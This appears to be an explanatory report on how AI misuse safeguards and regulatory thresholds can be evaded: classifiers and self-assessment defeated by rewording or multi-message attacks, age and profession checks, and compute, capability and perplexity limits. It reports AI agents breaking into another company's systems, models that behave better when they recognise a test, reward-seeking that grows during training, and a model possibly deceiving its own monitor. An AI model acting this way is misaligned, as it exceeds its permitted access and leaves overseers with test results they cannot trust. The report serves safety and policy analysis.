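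Every filter that reads a conversation, including the stronger classifier in the cascade, is exposed to the attacker's words to some extent. Self-assessment is particularly risky because it is likely to fail in the same conversations where Claude does. Suppose Claude refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 30. If it flags all 70 refused requests and 8 of the answered ones, it has flagged 78% overall, but only 27% of the conversations in which it did something harmful. The real split may be much better, but the example shows why the catch rate for answered requests matters more than the overall rate.

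One test suggests that attackers can get past self-assessment when it is used to block responses in real time. According to 凤凰网, it reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a refusal and keep rewording. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment without showing users the result. Attackers get an answer whether or not they are flagged and can't tell which happened, so they learn nothing from repeated attempts and may add to the evidence against them.

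The drawback is that the review comes after the answer. This is acceptable for scams, which need many conversations to make money, because closing the account prevents most of the harm. Review helps much less against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. For such requests, Anthropic still depends on filters that can block the answer as Claude writes it, and an attacker can observe those filters' decisions.

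Self-assessment improves with model size. 凤凰网 reports that in tests on four sizes of model, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. But a more capable model might also be better at deceiving its own monitor, if it ever had a reason to. A model that misled users in its answers could also give misleading assessments.

### Risk spread over many messages

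A user can also avoid looking suspicious by spreading a harmful project over many messages that each look ordinary. Only the combination is suspicious, and whether a filter detects it depends on how the filter turns a long conversation into one estimate of suspicion.

Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 100 and escalates a conversation at 50. If it averages the scores, harmless messages can hide a dangerous one. One message that scores 90 among nine that score 10 gives an average of 18. Using the highest score instead would catch that message but miss ten messages that each score 30 and are dangerous only together. It would also cause more false alarms in long conversations. If each harmless message has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has nearly a 10% chance of being escalated.

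The probe in Anthropic's cascade avoids the simplest form of dilution. It averages its scores over 16 tokens in training and gives older tokens progressively less weight in use, so a long harmless opening soon drops out of the average. Earlier messages can still affect the score indirectly, because Claude's internal activity at each token depends on everything before it. This can help the probe respond to a request that makes sense only in light of those messages, but it can also make the probe less accurate if they make the request look innocent. Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their probe tests to 20,000 tokens, so the tests provide little evidence about much longer conversations.

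Dai and colleagues studied this problem in AI agents, which can run commands and change files as well as write text. Before each action, their defence, ReDiR, compresses the whole conversation into a short internal summary of how safe the conversation is and feeds it into the model, which can then stop instead of acting. They trained the summary by showing the same model each task in two forms, one stated openly and the other spread over several messages, and teaching it to match its safe behaviour on the first form when given the second.

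On three small open models, ReDiR reduced the success rate of such attacks to below 8%, compared with about 20% to 34% for the best competing defence. The rate stayed below 7% with eight kinds of tool that were not used in training. Dai and colleagues also found that harmless history did not consistently dilute the signal. This is encouraging, but their attacker knew only which tools the agent had and how it responded. An attacker who could study ReDiR itself might choose the history more carefully.

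Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if the user starts a new one for each step. Some harm is also visible only across many conversations. As Anthropic noted when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click doesn't give any filter enough information to distinguish the two.

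Companies therefore look for patterns across an account's requests, as self-assessment does with its nightly grouping. This requires keeping some record of the conversations, which some business customers don't allow Anthropic to do. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service for these customers that detects misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The service was released for public testing in November 2026.

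An attacker can respond by splitting the work among several accounts, as with image classifiers that monitor queries by account. The manipulation cost is then the price of the extra accounts plus the effort of keeping the company from linking them.

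## Chatbot safeguards that depend on the user's apparent age or profession

A conversation filter checks what a user asks, but the right answer can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI gives teenagers a version of ChatGPT with stricter content rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both help verified security professionals with hacking tasks that they refuse to help other customers with. Neither company can see its users, so both rely on signals of age or profession, and some users want to seem older or better qualified than they are.

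### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Its signals include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and usage patterns over time. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

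According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users who give an age from 13 to 17 get a stricter version of ChatGPT, as do accounts that a model places under 18. OpenAI also applies the stricter rules when it is unsure of someone's age. It designed this version to reduce exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

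An adult can remove the age-based restrictions by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. This prevents the adult from being misclassified again, but if Persona mistakes a teenager for an adult, age prediction can no longer correct the error.

OpenAI does not publish how much weight each signal has. The table rates the signals by how easily a teenager could change them.

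| Signal | Who controls it | What changing it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | The user | Almost nothing |
| Topics of conversation | The user | Giving up help with some subjects, such as schoolwork |
| Hours of activity | The user, within limits set by school and parents | Daily inconvenience |
| Usage patterns over time | The user | Sustained effort, without knowing which patterns count |
| Age of the account | Nobody can speed it up | Waiting |

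The topics a user raises are the hardest signal to fake, because a teenager who wants help with algebra homework has to mention algebra. But parents and teachers ask about algebra too. The age of an account is also weaker evidence of adulthood than it looks, since a 17-year-old may have opened hers at 13.

### Errors in both directions

OpenAI has not published how often its system misses teenagers or wrongly restricts adults. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system at one point mistook underage users for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its algorithm meets industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% miss rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version.

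The evidence on adults misclassified as teenagers is only anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult customers who were given the teenage version. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults, a false positive rate of 1% would restrict 9 million. If OpenAI could halve the number of teenagers it misses by lowering the threshold, but this raised the false positive rate to 5%, it would protect 6 million more teenagers and restrict 36 million more adults.

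The selfie check makes that tradeoff easier to accept, because adults wrongly placed in the teenage version can use it to get out. OpenAI also has a financial reason to keep the threshold high, since it shows no ads in the teenage version.

The most detailed outside test suggests that the model can miss teenagers who make no effort to hide their age. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media organisation Common Sense Media, sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026) writes for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version.

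If the model missed each teenager's account independently at the reported rate of 12%, it would miss both test accounts only 1.4% of the time. The reported rate may include teenagers who gave their real age, or the model may need more than a week of history. The test accounts also came from one group of testers, so the model may have missed both for the same reason. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's stricter default did not apply, even though a user who claims to be 13 is at least an uncertain case.

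Signals that build up slowly are harder to fake, but they leave new accounts with less protection. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute found this problem with alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts or self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and triggered no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, though Fowler reports failures well beyond that period.

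### Checking a face near the age limit

The selfie check also has to estimate age, unless the user adds an ID. These estimates are least reliable for people close to the age limit. A hypothetical program whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years can illustrate the difference between a threshold at 18 and one that leaves a three-year buffer.

| True age | Accepted as an adult, threshold 18 | Accepted as an adult, threshold 21 |
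|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 4% | 0.1% |
| 15½ | 16% | 1% |
| 17½ | 42% | 8% |
| 18½ | 58% | 16% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 95% |

The age buffer works like Challenge 25, the policy under which shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID. To keep out most minors, it also sends most 18-year-olds to a second check. The check is a nuisance even for those with a passport, and those without one will find it hard to pass.

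These figures are for a single attempt. If a 17½-year-old has an 8% chance of passing with the buffer and can try five times, her chance of passing at least once is 34%, assuming the attempts are independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because a program tends to make the same mistake about the same face.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator's March compliance update, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until it rated them as 16 or over. Some platforms also showed messages encouraging children to attempt a check after they had already given an age under 16. A stated age under 16 is a reliable signal, since few adults claim to be 14, but these platforms gave children a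 way to override it.

eSafety's *Early days* (2026) reports surveys of children and parents taken just before the law took effect and again three months later. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, so if nobody new joined, about four in five account holders kept theirs. Around half of the teenagers still using the platforms said that nobody had checked their age, according to The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media*. Others had claimed to be 16 or older, or had got past faulty checks.

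Much of the failure therefore seems to come from platforms that did not check users' ages, rather than from children's skill at evading checks. The survey may overstate how often platforms failed to check, because a child would not notice a check that ran in the background, as ChatGPT's does.

The regulator, eSafety, has since moved towards enforcement. But according to its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, it must prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and the continued presence of some children isn't enough to prove this. European payment law is stricter in this respect, because a firm whose fraud rate stays above the limit loses its exemption even if its efforts were reasonable.

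### Why a claimed profession proves little

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the attackers behind a cyber-espionage campaign had posed as security professionals.

A chatbot company can't simply refuse everyone who claims to be a security researcher. Real researchers look for weaknesses in software so that its owners can fix them, and they need much of the same help as an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be used to fix the code or to break into it.

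Suppose 1% of the people who ask a chatbot for restricted help are attackers. If claiming to be a professional takes no effort and unlocks the help, everyone will make the claim, and 1% of those who make it will be attackers, so the company learns nothing from it. The claim may have been informative before it unlocked anything, as old cookies were before Google trusted them.

Charging everyone the same amount to claim a profession can exclude honest users and still admit attackers. Suppose access is worth $2,000 to an honest researcher and $5,000 to an attacker. A $3,000 fee would drive away the researcher and admit the attacker. The company needs a signal that costs honest users less than it costs attackers. A researcher who already has a passport, an employer and a professional certificate might spend $100 worth of time proving it, while an attacker might have to spend $6,000 on convincing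 substitutes, which is more than access is worth to him.

Monitoring after approval can make up for a weaker check. If the substitutes cost only $3,000, the attacker would apply. But if the company had a 50% chance of closing his account before he got anything useful, access would be worth only $2,500 to him, so he wouldn't apply.

### What verified professionals get

OpenAI started its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's programme, described in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has had three tiers since October. Both let approved customers do work that the companies' filters would otherwise block, including penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

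| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and intended security work | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A separate approval with stronger verification | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to a specialised cyber model |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
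| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of testing work, such as certificates or redacted reports | Penetration testing and developing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

The companies ask for more evidence before unlocking more dangerous help. According to OpenAI, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, and GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

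Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check with someone other than the applicant, such as a public registry or the body that issued a certificate. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and supplies recent evidence of its work. An attacker could register a firm and wait a year, as bot operators waited for their cookies to age, but would also need to employ certified testers and supply the evidence of recent work.

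Other requirements still depend on the applicant's honesty. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A false statement is easy to make, though a real company risks losing its access if Anthropic finds out.

Individuals who apply to OpenAI for trusted cyber access must show government ID and pass further identity and device checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that its holder is present. A verified account is more valuable to thieves, and the key makes it much harder to take over with a stolen password or browser profile.

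Approved customers are still subject to other safeguards. OpenAI says it can still block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, and reduced refusals apply only when a customer turns them on. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and leaves its biology safeguards in place. It normally requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data, so that people can review what its automated systems flag. An attacker who gains approval with a convincing identity therefore still faces some monitoring.

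A process for exempting verified professionals can also improve the default safeguards. It lets a company tighten the filters for everyone else without blocking more of the work of honest researchers who qualify.

### Privacy

Signals that are harder to fake usually reveal more about a person. TechRadar quotes Reddit users who objected to uploading selfies, including one who threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

 

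OpenAI replies that the selfie is optional, because users can keep using the teenage version without one. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. That limits what a leak could expose, but OpenAI can still link the date of birth to the account.

Age prediction also reduces privacy, even though it doesn't require documents. OpenAI infers users' ages by analysing when they use ChatGPT and what they discuss. Users can stop this analysis by verifying their age once with a document or their face.

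Security firms are often more concerned about their clients' secrets, since a record of a penetration test may describe unfixed weaknesses. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones store the records in cloud systems they control. This protects the clients better, but monitoring then depends on how well Anthropic's checks work on data it doesn't hold.

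### People who cannot provide the evidence

An adult can verify their age with a selfie if they have no passport or driving licence, or with an ID if they have no camera. Someone who looks young and has no ID may be unable to verify their age, and in Italy Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. Most adults who can't verify their age suffer fairly little harm, because they lose access to some content but can still use the rest of ChatGPT.

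Access rules can exclude honest security researchers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals can't apply for either company's penetration-testing tiers, however skilled they are. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules may reduce the risk that someone passes the tools on, but they judge applicants partly by circumstances they can't change.

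The companies respond that ordinary models still help with everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code and fixing known weaknesses. That is enough for most programmers, but not for an independent researcher who needs to show that a weakness is real. Attackers may also be able to use other models. When OpenAI launched its programme, it expected many capable models to become widely available soon, including ones that people can download and run themselves.

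### Stolen and borrowed identities

A stolen ID is harder to use when Persona compares it with a live selfie, and a physical security key helps prevent others from taking over a verified account. But as with trusted-traveller programmes, checking someone's identity doesn't establish what they will do, so neither measure does much to stop verified users from sharing or misusing their access. An adult can verify an account that a teenager then uses, and an employee of an approved firm can misuse access that the firm obtained honestly.

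Limits on the number of users and rules that restrict access to named teams help with the second problem. Anthropic's lowest tier is looser on Team plans, where approval covers every user in the organisation. OpenAI has less information for age checks because it stops predicting a user's age after verification. If it kept running its age-prediction model and asked for a new selfie when an account strongly resembled a teenager's, it would catch some borrowed identities, but it would also wrongly flag some adults who had already verified their age.

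Verification can fail even when applicants don't deceive anyone. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals after discovering a technical problem in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. It has not published how many accounts the problem affected or whether anyone misused them.

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The checks probably deter people who would lie in a chat but wouldn't forge a document or risk their reputation. A government-backed espionage group can afford a registered company and real employees, so monitoring after approval matters more against such a group than the initial checks.

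## Safeguards that begin above a capability or size threshold

Strict filters and identity checks cost money and get in the way of harmless users, so developers reserve them for their most capable models. Laws and company policies usually set a threshold for when a model is dangerous enough to need them, and extra duties or safeguards apply above it. Here the party being examined is the developer, which chooses how to train the model and often runs the tests as well.

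### What the thresholds measure

The European Union and California both start from the amount of computation used to train a model, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs (single additions or multiplications). A developer can estimate this number before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

Companies' own safety frameworks are based on what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological weapons. To test for it, a developer can have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

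| Rule | Signal | Threshold | What begins there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOPs | Tests against attacks, work to reduce large-scale risks, incident reports, protection against theft |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | Training compute, and revenue for some duties | 10²⁶ FLOPs, and $500 million a year | Safety disclosures and incident reports, plus a published plan for catastrophic risks above the revenue line |
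| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability | For example, significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Misuse filters and stronger protection against theft |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability | "High", meaning the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capability | A "critical capability level" for each kind of risk | Security and release safeguards matched to the level |

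The laws mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks, while the companies use their frameworks to decide which protections a model gets. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy and says it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Capability-based rules work only if the tests of capability are accurate. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that these tests were not on track to fill the role companies and governments expected of them.

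### Spanish firms just below €6 million

There are too few AI developers to measure statistically how they respond to a threshold, but Spain has thousands of firms near a threshold for closer tax monitoring. Since 1995, a special unit of the Spanish tax authority has monitored firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms above and below the threshold pay the same taxes and file the same forms, but the special unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms cluster just below the threshold to avoid the unit. The estimates here come from their 2015 working paper, which uses data on 285,570 firms from 1995 to 2007.

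To measure the response, they had to estimate what the distribution of firms would have looked like without the line:

1. They sorted firms into narrow bands of revenue and counted the firms in each band.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around €6 million. The curve shows how many firms each band would probably contain if the line did not exist.
3. Below the line, they counted how many more firms there were than the curve predicted. Above it, they counted how many were missing.
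4. They moved the upper end of the omitted region until the two numbers roughly matched, because every extra firm below the line should be missing from above it. This happened at about €6.53 million.

Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms for every €10,000 of revenue near the line, and there are 940 extra firms just below it. Those firms would normally occupy a stretch of

940 ÷ 100 × €10,000 = €94,000.

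The actual estimate was also €94,000, or about 1.6% of revenue, an average that includes many firms that did not react. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the firms expected just above the line were still there, perhaps because hiding revenue would have cost them too much. Among the firms that did react, the average reduction was at least €276,000. For the marginal firm, which gains just enough from avoiding the unit to make the reduction worthwhile, it was as much as €520,000, or 8.7% of revenue.

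Firms could have got below the threshold by selling less or by hiding sales. The accounts suggest that at least some hid sales or falsified costs. Relative to revenue, firms just below the threshold reported more spending on materials and less on wages than firms just above it. Overstating spending on materials and understating wages both reduce tax, and a firm that only sold less would have no reason to report costs this way.

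The response was strongest where sales leave a paper trail. When a manufacturer sells to another business, the buyer records the purchase to claim a tax credit, so an auditor can compare the two sets of accounts. A restaurant's customers rarely keep receipts. The average reduction was between €110,000 and €150,000 in sectors that made less than 10% of their sales to consumers, such as metal manufacturing, and between €60,000 and €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels.

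This fits the earlier condition for when manipulation is worthwhile, since the special unit's extra auditors are most effective when they have records to compare. Restaurants have less to fear from the unit than manufacturers, although they may well evade more tax.

The firms also seem to have cared more about inspection than about tax rates. Spain offered a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower to small firms, defined by a separate revenue limit, but Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no clustering below that limit.

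### How AI developers differ

With only a dozen developers, a regulator could not detect manipulation by looking for a cluster just below the threshold. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, it might have been trying to stay under California's threshold or using the amount of compute that suited the project.

AI developers also have a reason to show high scores. A Spanish firm can keep the money from a sale it does not report, but a developer that makes its model look less capable to everyone loses customers. This incentive only protects signals that customers care about, such as programming scores. Customers don't subscribe because a model scores high on helping novices with biological weapons, and they have even less reason to care how much compute went into training. The developer would rather spend less on compute anyway.

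Spain kept its threshold at €6 million while the economy grew, and the number of firms above it rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007. By contrast, a fixed compute threshold tends to cover fewer of the models that matter over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

### When compute stops tracking danger

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

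McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The signal can fail in this way without anyone manipulating it. He said that relying on the 10²⁶ line also meant that regulation had not covered that summer's incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of another company's systems.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would probably bring more of its own models under regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOPs for leading models is compatible with McCandlish's statement, which covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest. A revenue condition like California's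 would address much of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties.

A model can also become more useful after training if its owner uses more compute on each answer. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time and its user can recognise a correct solution. One attempt will probably fail, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed. The extra attempts don't change the training compute, so they wouldn't count toward either law's threshold.

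*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, weakens the signal further. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token of text, while generating text takes about two. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters learned from 50 trillion tokens. Its training took

6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs,

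which is above both legal thresholds. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens for a student with 100 billion parameters, which trains on ten trillion tokens in all. The total for the student is

(2 × 10¹² × 10¹²) + (6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³) = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs,

which is below both.

This example includes the compute used to generate training data, which the EU's rules count, but that is small compared with the compute used to train the teacher. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, though it may be much more capable than its own compute suggests. A company that owns both models still has duties for the teacher, but one that distils someone else's model may have none.

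In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define a compute measure that would hold up even if companies relabelled their work. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exclude some activities, such as narrow safety research, so that a limit on compute would not restrict them. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

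### Tests that depend on effort

A capability test measures the student model's abilities directly, so distillation cannot conceal them. But the result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) distinguishes in its forecasts between low and high *elicitation*, meaning how much work goes into the instructions, tools and surrounding software that help a model do well.

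Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model has a 30% chance of completing each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores 30% and stays below the threshold. With five independent attempts per task, it scores 83%. A developer under pressure to release the model can choose the one-attempt test without falsifying anything.

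Refusals can lower the score too. If a model refuses to answer questions about weapons, it may appear on a simple test to lack knowledge that a jailbreak could bring out. A developer has to test a version that does not refuse, or find another way to get past the refusals.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a diligent tester can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of ordinary tasks but only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is

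80% × 0.5% + 20% × 5% = 1.4%.

If its successor recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.7%. The successor looks half as dangerous, although it behaves no better in ordinary use.

This can happen without the developer wanting it, because a model that gets better at understanding its situation also gets better at recognizing artificial ones. Training may also teach a model to care about the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

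A model that acts to get high grades will do well on any test where it can work out what the grader rewards, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave when it isn't being graded. The study covers one training run, and the researchers had to teach the models what the grader rewarded, so it doesn't show how often a released model would behave this way. It does suggest that more of the same training can make a test result less trustworthy.

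### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different signal, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for basing these limits partly on perplexity.

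A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₙ*, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *pₙ*) ÷ *n*.

Perplexity reverses the logarithm. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity.

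*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pachocki published log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent OpenAI model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable gauge while models have quickly outgrown most benchmarks, although this change seems small for such a large difference in ability. He associates log-perplexities below 0.8 with the emergence of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

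On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the proposal. They want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

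They want shared limits because a careful company would otherwise fall behind. Anthropic had made a similar argument in February 2026, when it dropped an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Competition makes commitment as hard for AI developers as for banks that use credit data.

### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of a limit based on perplexity.

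His main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model gains from reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss. The table shows Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
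| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The capability score is Anthropic's own, but it puts many benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty and combines a model's results into one number, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

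Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's perplexity look worse without making the model any weaker (summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, an omission few users would care about. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. These tokens alone would add about 0.07 to its log-perplexity, nearly half the difference between GPT-4 and the recent model at 0.76.

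Comparisons between models can go wrong even when nobody cheats. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, points out that perplexity depends heavily on a model's vocabulary. If two models both give a word a probability of 1/16, one that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 16 on it, while one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4. Developers could avoid this by measuring log-perplexity per character instead of per token, but they would also need a shared set of texts, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

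Kaplan is also concerned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from its developer's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Results from Højmark and colleagues give some support to Kaplan's concern. If he is right, companies' response to the limit could make their models more dangerous without changing the signal.

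Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances beyond pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and he proposed using it alongside other measurements. He and Kaplan therefore disagree more about how much weight perplexity deserves than about whether it is enough. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development. It would restrain companies that did not try to get around it, but Kaplan's figures are a strong case against relying on it alone.

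### Safety margins and several measures

A developer can leave room for error by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed for warning signs that would appear at about a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute. This sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that a model could not become dangerous without a warning.

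A margin that once lasted a year can quickly become too small. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.02 would have lasted a company about 11 months under the old trend but less than seven weeks under the new one. The new trend rests on only a few models, so the exact pace is uncertain.

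Besides perplexity, Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose safeguards apply if any one of three measures passes its threshold, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But false alarms also become more common. If each measure wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, together they flag 27%.

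The errors may not be independent, though. A model that recognises tests, or a developer that puts little effort into them, could lower the scores on several at once. Combining measures that depend on different things helps more. Training compute, for instance, does not change when a model recognises a test, and a capability test still works on a model that has learned from another model's outputs.

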